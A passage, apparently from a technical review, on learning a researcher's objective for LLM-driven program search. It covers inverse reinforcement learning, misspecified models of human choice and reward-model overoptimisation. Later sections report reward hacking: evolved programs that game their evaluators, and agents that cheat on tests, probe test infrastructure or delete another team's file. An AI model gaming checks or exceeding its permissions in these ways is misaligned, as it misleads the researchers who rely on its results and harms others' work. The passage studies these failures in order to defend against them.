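The same calculation works for K. If neither weight can be negative, the choices on the first server allow any weight e on energy from 0 to 4. K then leads G by 16 − 10e points, which is between −24 and 16. Using the midpoint, −4, as the estimate gives an error of at most 20. If the loss is the number of points by which the chosen program falls short of the best one, G can lose at most 16 and K at most 24, so G is the robust choice.

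According to the second server, however, the researcher's weight on energy is 1, and they would prefer K by six points. The robust choice is then the wrong program, although the six-point loss is within the guaranteed limit of 16. A worst-case rule gives an extreme objective as much influence as a plausible one, and in a search for new methods it will often favour the familiar program.

Another option is to average over the feasible objectives. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use a kind of average reward to transfer an expert's behaviour to new environments. If every weight between 0 and 4 is equally likely, K's average lead is −4, which again favours G. A different starting belief could favour K. More data from the first server would never correct that belief, because objectives that predict the same answers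 keep their relative probabilities.

Asking the researcher to compare K with G would help more than either rule. A correct answer would show whether the weight on energy is above or below 1.6, which settles the choice between the two programs. A search could calculate the range for every promising new program and ask only when the range includes zero. If K had used seven kilojoules instead of 12, its lead would have been 16 − 5e, and the search would still have needed to ask the researcher. At five kilojoules, the lead would have been 16 − 3e, which is positive for every weight up to 4, so the search could have continued without asking.

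## When the model of the researcher is wrong

Asking the researcher to compare K with G resolves the question only if the answer is correct. The methods described so far allow for errors with a choice model, usually one in which people err at random and less often when one option is much better. Real errors can also be systematic. For example, a researcher may favour whichever program appears on the right of the screen, or name an exemplar without having seen a better program. If the choice model leaves out such a pattern, it is fitted into the utility function as if it were a preference, and further answers only make the wrong result look more certain.

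Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that without further assumptions, a system cannot learn both the researcher's errors and preferences from the same choices, however many it is given.

### One choice, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer who knows the person's complete behaviour π looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π. Every possible reward function belongs to such a pair, because one can always define a planner that produces π for any reward function.

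The table applies this to a researcher who picks Q from the load balancers P, Q and R. Suppose the true weight on balance is 0.6, which gives Q a utility of 0.756, R 0.740 and P 0.660. The last column shows how each explanation would rank a new program that beats Q on both metrics.

| How the researcher chooses | Utility function | Rank of the new program |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 0.6 × balance + 0.4 × speed | Above Q |
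| Takes the worst option | The same, multiplied by −1 | Below Q |
| Takes Q regardless of utility | 0 for every program | Level with Q |
| Takes the best option | 1 for Q, 0 for all others | Below Q |

All four explanations fit the choice perfectly. Scientists often choose the simplest such explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits produces the behaviour π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Explanations like the last two in the table need only π and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first.

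The true pair is probably more complex than the pairs that only restate the behaviour, because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that the true pair is more complex with examples, but leave it as a conjecture.

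The result depends on the programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair has a very short code, but only by knowing the true pair already. Counting running time as well as length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes the simplest bad explanations, but one can build others by using one bad explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

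### Evidence from outside the choices

People regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone. One example is the rule that more of a good metric is better, which Wang and colleagues built into their networks. In its strict form, this rule excludes every explanation in the table except the correct one.

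How strongly a researcher's errors affect each metric cannot be inferred from choices made with a single interface layout. Suppose the interface shows speed in large type, which leads the researcher to give it twice the weight they would on reflection. If their true weights are 0.75 for balance and 0.25 for speed, they will choose exactly like an unbiased researcher with a weight of 0.6 for balance, because 0.75 / (0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.6. Only other evidence, such as choices made with a different layout, could distinguish the two researchers.

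Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the value of other evidence with a hand of poker. Alice holds cards that only one unlikely hand can beat, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning cards. These opposite goals lead to the same move. Inspecting her reasoning would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, though interpreting that behaviour again requires assumptions about her.

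A system can also ask the researcher. Speech is a form of behaviour, so the system has to assume that the researcher is sincere and knows what they want. Sincerity is safe to assume here, but self-knowledge is less so, because people's descriptions of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one experiment, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one.

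If psychologists have already measured a bias, the choice model can include it. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this idea with simulated people. When the software was given a person's bias, the bias sometimes made their reward easier to infer. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference much more than the biases did. One simulated person, who could plan only a few steps ahead, walked to a nearby reward because a larger one was beyond that range. Software that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

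Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review efforts to model impatience and attitudes to risk, and to learn biases from data. They expect every model of human behaviour to remain at least slightly wrong. The practical question is therefore how much a slight error matters.

### How much error a method can tolerate

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies mathematically how a wrong model of behaviour affects the inferred reward. Let f be the assumed model of behaviour and g the true one. The core of the paper's definition is that f is robust to g, with tolerance ε, if every reward inferred using f from behaviour produced by g lies within distance ε of the true reward.

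Their distance, a STARC metric, first removes from each reward any part, such as potential shaping, that cannot affect how the reward ranks policies. It then scales both rewards to length 1 and takes half the straight-line distance between them. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are unrelated and have a distance near 0.5. A small distance guarantees that pursuing one reward sacrifices little of the other.

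For a choice among finished programs, the first step amounts to subtracting the average utility. The distance calculated this way for P, Q and R is only 0.06 between weights of 0.5 and 0.6 on balance. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 both rank Q first, but they are 0.54 apart because R is almost as good as Q at 0.6 and the worst of the three at 0.8.

The table summarises the main results for noisily rational behaviour.

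| Error in the assumed model | Possible distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong noise level, by any amount | 0 |
| Wrong discount factor, by any amount | About 0.5 |
| Wrong probabilities of outcomes, by any amount | About 0.5 |
| Slight error in the observed behaviour | Close to 1 |

A wrong noise level is harmless because it multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number, but a wrong discount factor can reverse which option looks better. Suppose an operator can use a cheap machine that is 84 points better now but 100 points worse one step later. With a discount factor of 0.8, the cheap machine leads by 84 − 80 = 4 points, so the operator usually picks it. Software that assumes a factor of 0.9 will infer a reward under which the machine leads by 4 points at 0.9, but under the true reward it trails by 6 points at that factor. If the later loss were 1,000 points, an error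 of 0.01 in the factor could cause the same reversal.

In the earlier machine example, with £7 saved now and £4 paid later, mistaking 0.8 for 0.9 only reduces the lead from 3.8 to 3.4. The theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out extreme rewards in advance could avoid some of these failures, provided this doesn't rule out the true reward.

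They illustrate wrong outcome probabilities with a robot on a slippery floor, where a step to the right ends straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these outcomes averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If the signs are reversed for steps to the left, the two rewards lead to the same behaviour on this floor. On a firm floor, where every step goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

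Finished programs have no later steps to discount, but researchers do have beliefs about how a program will be used. By the earlier estimate, saving 18 milliseconds is worth about 60 times as much if the load balancer runs every second as if it runs every minute. A researcher who wrongly believed it ran every second could choose the faster program, and the system would record a strong preference for speed.

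The last row of the table reflects the fact that opposite preferences can lead to nearly the same choices when choices are noisy. If A's utility is higher than B's by one hundredth of the noise parameter, the researcher picks A 50.25 per cent of the time. If it is lower by the same amount, they pick A 49.75 per cent of the time. Mistaking one preference for the other does little harm when the researcher barely cares, but a researcher who cares a great deal and answers almost at random would produce the same percentages.

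Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They also construct a tiny bias that ruins the inference, but it has to affect exactly the actions that appear in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the true and the assumed behaviour, and c measures how sharply choices depend on the parameters. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the error. Roughly, the condition means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. In grid mazes and a lunar-landing game, with simulated biases and with human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

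Skalse and Abate object that the proof assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is rarely true in IRL. They also object that it is unclear how often the condition holds. The first objection is weaker when a researcher compares finished programs and only one weight is unknown. A logistic model of those comparisons satisfies the condition if the weight has a limited range and every answer depends on it, but the researcher's actual behaviour would also have to satisfy the condition.

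### A plan that the person will not follow

Most work on IRL assumes a constant discount factor. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025) show how this affects IRL in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the plan to buy and then exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

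A resolute person exercises anyway. A naïve person buys the membership but goes home instead of exercising, and a sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. Software that assumes a constant discount factor could explain the naïve person's behaviour only by inferring that buying the membership was no sacrifice.

Skalse and Abate prove that even if we know how the person discounts, the behaviour of any of these three types leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine the best policy under a constant discount factor. This holds in nearly every environment where tasks end after a limited number of steps, unless the two forms of discounting agree about the first step of delay. The result matters for learning from logs of step-by-step decisions, such as an operator's choices of cloud machines, and much less for learning from comparisons of finished programs.

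### Mistakes in answering

Researchers may judge programs by a quality that the system does not measure. Suppose a researcher with a weight of 0.6 on balance adds 0.03 to R's score because its code is easier to read than Q's. R then scores 0.770 against 0.756 for Q, so the researcher picks R. A system that models only balance and speed will infer from this choice that the weight on balance is below 0.45. It will then search for faster and less balanced programs instead of more readable ones.

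In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared short animations of robots. The interface showed each robot's score to help with close cases. In some comparisons, most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring robot because the other one's movements looked clumsy or indirect.

The position of an option can also affect choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. Suppose a program search always shows the faster program on the right, and this adds 0.03 to its apparent utility. At a weight of 0.6, Q truly leads the faster program, R, by 0.016, but R would appear to lead by 0.014. Even with unlimited answers, the system would infer a weight of 0.33 instead of 0.6.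 Swapping the sides at random would let the system estimate the effect of position separately.

Fatigue makes answers noisier, and the harm depends on the order of the questions. If the noise parameter doubles halfway through a session that mixes all the metrics, the only effect is that the later answers are less informative. If the session tests speed first and memory use second, a model that assumes constant noise will estimate the weight on memory, relative to speed, at half its true value.

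Some people choose without paying attention. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) uses data from a field experiment by Mas and Pallais on real job choices, in which an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of participants chose at random. The estimate came from the number who picked a less flexible job even when it paid five dollars less. Researchers choosing their own software are probably more careful, but a single careless click can have a large effect. If one program leads by ten times the noise parameter, the odds against picking the other are about 22,000 to 1 under the logistic model. They fall to 7 to 1 under a model that allows for 25 per cent random answers, so a mistaken click changes that model's estimates much less.

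Asking people to explain their choices is not a reliable check. Wu had 50 online workers choose the better of two chatbot answers and then justify the choice. In four trials per person, the justification page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. The workers missed 91 per cent of these swaps. The original choices may still have been sound, because the swap came afterwards. But researchers who review a list of their earlier choices might approve it even if it contains errors.

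Wu also trained reward models after reversing 30 per cent of the choices in the data. Reversing the clearest choices changed the smaller model's preference in 23 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the closest choices. This is a problem for rules such as EUBO, which tend to select close pairs, where people err most. Standard checks may not detect the problem, because randomly reversing 10 per cent of the choices lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

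Response times could add information that the choices lack. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to interpret answers pooled from people with different preferences. In its psychological model, people gather evidence until it clearly favours one option, so close comparisons take longer. If two members of a team slightly prefer A and a third strongly prefers B, most of their choices favour A, but the third member's quicker answers would suggest a stronger preference. A researcher using a program search might also answer slowly because of an interruption.

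### A better program that the researcher never saw

A system that learns from an exemplar has to assume which alternatives the researcher rejected. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

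The same mistake can affect the exemplar Q. The lower limit of the earlier range for the weight on balance, 0.45 to 0.88, depends on the researcher having rejected R. If they did not know about R, that limit has no basis. A researcher with a weight of 0.3 who had seen only P and Q would name Q, even though R would give them a higher utility (0.845 against 0.828).

Allowing for noise in the choice does not correct this. The table gives the probabilities of the five possible weights after the researcher names Q, with a noise parameter of 0.03.

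| Weight on balance | Best program | If they saw P, Q and R | If they saw only P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | R | 10% | 23% |
| 0.3 | R | 17% | 23% |
| 0.5 | Q | 25% | 23% |
| 0.7 | Q | 30% | 21% |
| 0.9 | P | 19% | 10% |

The recommendation depends on whether we assume the researcher saw R. If they saw all three programs, Q has the highest expected utility, but if they saw only P and Q, R is very slightly ahead.

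Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in grid worlds, with 24 cases of each kind. They measured regret, the reward lost by inferring from the wrong list of options instead of the correct one. Negative regret means that the wrong list happened to help.

| Could the person choose the best option? | Options on the assumed list | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Some extra | −0.04 |
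| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Some extra | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

Assuming that the researcher saw R therefore does no harm on average if Q is the best program for them, but does harm if R is. The result in the last row is far worse because the person's choice can be the worst option on the assumed list, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.

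A program search could easily create this situation. After the researcher names Q, the search finds better programs and deletes the older ones that the researcher had rejected. If the system later compares Q with the programs still in its database, Q may be the slowest and least balanced. To avoid this, the system can record which programs the researcher had looked at when they named Q. It can also ask the researcher to compare Q with R, since a single comparison would replace the assumption with evidence.

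### Weights set by hand as evidence

Many researchers who use a program search have already written down a score, even if they do not fully trust it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a hand-written reward as evidence about what its designer wants instead of as the definition. They assume that a designer tends to choose weights that lead to good results in the setting where they test them. If v stands for the written weights and w for the true ones, the probability that the designer writes v is

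P(v given w) ∝ exp(β × U),

where U is the expected true utility of the behaviour that v produces in the test setting, and β is higher for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w.

Suppose a researcher gives balance a weight of 0.5, and the search returns Q from P, Q and R. If they could have written any of the five weights in the table above, and β is 1/0.03, then the five possible true weights, from 0.1 to 0.9, have probabilities of 9, 15, 23, 29 and 24 per cent. The most probable true weight is 0.7, although the researcher wrote 0.5. Writing 0.7 would have given the same probabilities, because it also selects Q, and the probabilities depend on the result the researcher accepted rather than the number they wrote.

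Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target. The training maps contained dirt and grass, and the test maps also contained lava, which the written reward did not cover. The weight on lava could not affect the robot's behaviour in training, so its value remained uncertain. The robot chose the route with the best worst-case result across a sample of plausible rewards. In the simple versions of the task, it reliably avoided the lava, whereas a robot that followed the written reward literally could drive through it.

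In another version, two sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps some lava gave target-like readings on one of them. The robot went to a target that both sensors detected. Both robots did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier that first sorted all terrain into the familiar types. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label some lava as the target. The new method had difficulty because it had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the raw readings, and work out how uncertain that reward was. All the designers in these tests were simulated.

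Such caution can rule out options the researcher would prefer, as it did when a worst-case rule rejected program K. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava, and they expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the method's assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and comes close to choosing the best version of it to write down. If the Berkeley group did not compare the load balancers that other weights would produce, β should be close to zero, and the group's equal weights would reveal almost nothing about what it wanted.

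## What a program search does to a flawed objective

An objective can contain errors and still rank most existing programs correctly. A program search is more likely to expose those errors, because it keeps producing new programs and builds on those that score highest. If some kind of broken program gets a high score, a long enough search will probably find it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that defeats its purpose. Cheng and colleagues describe several cases of it with scores they had written by hand.

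### Four ways to beat an evaluator

In the load-balancing task, one program achieved a high balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts zero weight. The balance factor measures how evenly the GPUs share the work but not how much of it they do. Four GPUs that process 100, 80, 60 and 40 tokens have a balance of 0.70, while four that process one token each have a perfect balance of 1. The group fixed the evaluator by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

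In Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, the goal is to find the cheapest way to copy data from one cloud region to several others. The language model was supposed to improve only the function that chooses the routes. When the group let it rewrite the whole file, it produced a program that left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90 per cent. The score depended on the total cost of the transfers but not on whether every destination received all the data. The group's remedy is to restrict edits to marked parts of the file, so the code that sends the data stays fixed.

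The third task, Prism, is to place language models on shared GPUs so that each GPU has enough spare memory for the requests it will receive. In one program, the search deleted the variable that held the memory limit, so checking the limit caused an error, which the program caught and ignored. The researchers had included the limit, but in code that the search could change. Restricted edits solve this too, because the limit can sit outside the editable part.

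The fourth case was a team of language model agents that writes software. The score was 1/(1 + number of failures), and the failures included mistakes in verification. A search that could change the number and types of agents removed the verifying agent. On a separate programming benchmark, the team's success rate fell from 40 to 30 per cent, while the best evolved version reached 53 per cent.

### What the researcher would have seen

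Whether a researcher would have caught these programs through pairwise comparisons depends on what the screen shows. Suppose the load balancer Q from the earlier examples, with a balance of 0.66 and a speed of 0.90, appears next to a broken program V, with a balance of 0.98 and a speed of 0.95. A researcher who sees only these numbers will choose V, and a utility function that increases with both scores will also rank V first.

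Suppose the screen also shows how many experts have a copy, and the researcher chooses Q. No weighted sum of balance and speed can favour Q, because V scores higher at every weight. At a weight of 0.6 on balance, V leads by 0.21. With the error size assumed earlier (a standard deviation of 0.05), the choice model gives the researcher's answer a probability of about 1 in 90,000. The system would then treat a correct answer as a very unlikely mistake. It could instead treat the surprising answer as a sign that a metric is missing, and ask the researcher for a reason.

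An exemplar would have helped even less. Q gives every expert a copy, but so did all the programs the researcher had rejected before V appeared, so comparing Q with them gives no evidence that copies matter. A reward function written as code, like GRACE's, could include the condition that every expert has a copy, but only if the language model generated it or someone supplied V as a negative example.

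The data-transfer program would have been easier to catch. The best valid program saved 31 per cent compared with sending the data separately to each destination, so a saving of 90 per cent should make a researcher suspicious. The placement program would have looked like a good solution to anyone who did not add up the memory used on each GPU.

People can also be fooled when they watch the behaviour itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

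### Picking the best of many estimates

A learned objective can omit something important, just as a hand-written score can. It also contains estimation errors, and a search favours candidates whose errors make them look better than they are. Suppose the true utilities of the candidate programs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the learned objective adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. The search returns the candidate with the highest estimate. The table gives that candidate's average utility.

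| Candidates | Estimated utility | True utility | True utility if 1 in 1,000 is a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −2.32 |

In the third column, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. With normal distributions centred on zero, the expected true utility of a candidate is

estimate × Var(utility) / (Var(utility) + Var(error)),

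and the two variances are equal here. More searching still leads to better programs, although they always fall short of their estimates. Gao and colleagues point out that errors of this kind alone can never make the true result worse as the estimate rises.

The last column adds programs unlike any that the researcher compared. One candidate in 1,000 has a true utility of −5, but the learned objective scores it at 10. A search with 100 candidates includes such a program about 10 per cent of the time, and a search with 1,000 does so 63 per cent of the time. The search selects such a program whenever one appears, so beyond a certain point a longer search gives a worse result.

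The table treats the candidates as independent, but a program search builds new candidates from the ones that scored best. A program that exploits an error in the objective will have many descendants, and they will often exploit the same error.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Because human judgements would have been too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled pairs of answers, and the group trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and used the large model's score as the true reward.

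They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores are used to train the language model itself. The true reward rose at first and later fell under both methods, even as the proxy's scores continued to rise. These formulas fit the true reward R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

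Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n reward peaks at d = 2, when n is about 150, and returns to zero at d = 4, when n is about 24 million. The group chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

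Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were little better than guessing. A utility function with two or three weights needs far fewer comparisons, because its inputs are a few numbers rather than whole texts.

The group found no simple formula for the effect of additional comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since derived one. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

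σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new request. With σ and p both equal to 1 and no limit from K, 75 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.17. Doubling the number to 150 raises the limit to 3.38, or by about 7 per cent.

The formula also suggests how long to search. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in line with ln M. For best-of-n, this means the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

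They tested the formula on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The highest true reward followed the predicted curve closely, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of the logarithm. They found that highest reward by using the large model to check each value of n up to 8,192. A researcher has no such model for deciding when to stop the search.

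The theory also assumes that the candidates' true rewards are independent, so comparisons provide no information about a candidate outside the data. A utility function over metrics can help evaluate such a candidate, because preferences about speed and balance carry over to new programs. It loses this advantage when a new program is broken in a way that no metric records.

### Rewards that depend on the wrong features

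A learned objective can predict new choices well and still fail when a system optimises it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward functions on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements. A known true reward determined the labels. The table shows how accurately the learned rewards predicted the preferred movement in new pairs, and how often robots trained on each reward succeeded.

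| Task | Accuracy on new pairs (%) | Success with learned reward (%) | Success with true reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feed a patient | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

In the data for the first task, fast arm movements happened to earn slightly higher rewards, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The trained robot folded its arm and spun very fast, which earned a much higher learned reward than reaching the target. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the patient. The learned reward relied on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them, so it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head.

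Missing information caused an even larger failure. When the reward function had no information about the food, feeding success fell from 97 to 4 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled what was on it. A robot with the same limited observations succeeded 99 per cent of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the learned reward caused the failure. The Berkeley load balancer is a similar case, because its score did not include whether every expert had a copy, which the researchers cared about.

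Removing irrelevant features from the inputs generally helped. This is a reason to base the utility function on a few carefully chosen metrics. A learned objective that also takes the code as input might reward short programs just because the researcher's favourites happened to be short. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar problem in language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as the length of an answer. Correcting for length did not prevent quality from declining later.

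### How often current agents cheat

A language model writes the candidates in a program search, so the number of hacks also depends on how readily the model takes shortcuts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

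*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

Even a 0.8 per cent rate of hacking could matter in a program search. If each of 100 proposals had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of containing a hack, 55 per cent of runs would include at least one. At 8 per cent, almost every run would. The true rates for program search could be higher or lower, since Gray Swan tested different tasks. An honest mistake that raises the score has the same effect as a hack, because the search will keep the program and build on it.

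Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and stricter instructions made four models cheat more. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test infrastructure.

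### Checks that the weights cannot override

If every load balancer must give each expert a copy, speed cannot make up for breaking that rule, whatever weights the system learns. ShinkaEvolve applies this principle by building only on candidates that pass a correctness check. OpenEvolve does not have this requirement. Cheng and colleagues compared the two systems, but the systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much the requirement contributes.

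In the earlier calculation, with 1,000 candidates, a check that catches nine out of ten hacks raises the winner's average true utility from −2.32 to 1.60. With the same check and 10,000 candidates, the average falls back to −2.16. An imperfect check therefore allows a longer search but does not remove the danger of selecting a hack.

The program must also be unable to tamper with the check. In the placement task, the evaluator could calculate each GPU's memory use from the final placement, in code that the search cannot edit. Someone also has to think of the check, and the Berkeley group added its rule for the load balancer only after seeing the hack. Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve had similar experiences. The Berkeley group recommends including, from the start, tests designed to expose such loopholes.

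### New comparisons on the latest winners

Collecting new comparisons during the search corrects the objective for the kinds of programs the search is currently exploring. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If training is split into k equal stages, each with a new proxy, the true reward is β × d × ln k higher than with a single stage. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 4, using four stages instead of one raises it from 2.6 to 4.0. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances add up. In this estimate, the new proxies do not correct ordinary estimation errors, which Gao and colleagues associate with α.

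Refitting the reward helped in the chatbot study described earlier, but Tien and colleagues had less success with a similar approach in a preliminary test with robots. They repeated the cycle 50 times, each time comparing ten new movements with one another and with the older ones. The learned reward still appeared to depend on the wrong features, even though all the labels came from the true reward.

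A program search could show the researcher each new leader next to the previous one. To catch a program like V, the researcher would have to examine what the program does, which would take longer than comparing metrics.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A cautious search can subtract a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimate:

score = estimate − c × standard deviation.

Suppose the best ordinary program has an estimate of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while a hack has an estimate of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. If the score is the estimate minus c standard deviations, then with c = 1 the hack scores 5 and the ordinary program 2.5. Raising c to 2 lowers the hack's score to 0 and the ordinary program's to 1.5, so the ordinary program ranks first.

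The penalty works only if the model's prediction for the hack is uncertain. A broken load balancer with a balance of 0.70 and a speed of 0.92 would have much the same metrics as programs the researcher had already compared, so a utility function over those metrics would rate it as good with little uncertainty.

Aouad and colleagues review studies in which cautious estimates and ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation. In one of these, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

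Penalising distance from the data has worked less well. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect on the true reward as stopping early. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise movements unlike those in the comparisons and penalised the robot for making them. The robot learned to exploit the classifier too, and performed even worse.

Any such penalty also penalises good new ideas, because the model's predictions are uncertain for a program much faster than any the researcher has compared. Using the uncertainty to trigger new questions, as suggested earlier, would avoid this.

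### Restricted edits

Cheng and colleagues report that reward hacking was more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits, but they do not give rates. In their examples, limiting edits would have prevented the data-transfer and placement hacks, which changed code outside the algorithm. It would probably not have prevented the load-balancing hack, because the algorithm itself sets how many copies each expert gets.

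The group also suggests limiting how many lines each edit can change, which it compares to a penalty on KL divergence. But small edits add up, so after 100 rounds a program can be very different from the original.

Tight restrictions can also prevent larger changes that would improve the program. The group therefore recommends starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before that, the researcher should remove from the program any code that does not need to evolve. In the published settings for the experiments, OpenEvolve did not allow full rewrites, while ShinkaEvolve used them for 30 per cent of its proposals.

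## Mathematicians who found their objective while searching

The Berkeley group repaired its evaluators after seeing how programs exploited them. Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve do the same, and in doing so they often discover that they had not fully worked out what they were looking for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 of these mathematicians for three months, during which they created more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each.

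The participants were faculty members and senior researchers in the US and Europe, some of whom rarely write code. After a 45-minute introduction, each could use AlphaEvolve freely on their own research problems and ask its developers questions in a shared channel. After three or four weeks, the group interviewed them for up to an hour. Two researchers independently labelled passages in the interviews and messages without a fixed list of categories, then compared their labels, resolved the differences and grouped the labels into themes. Records of every experiment provided context.

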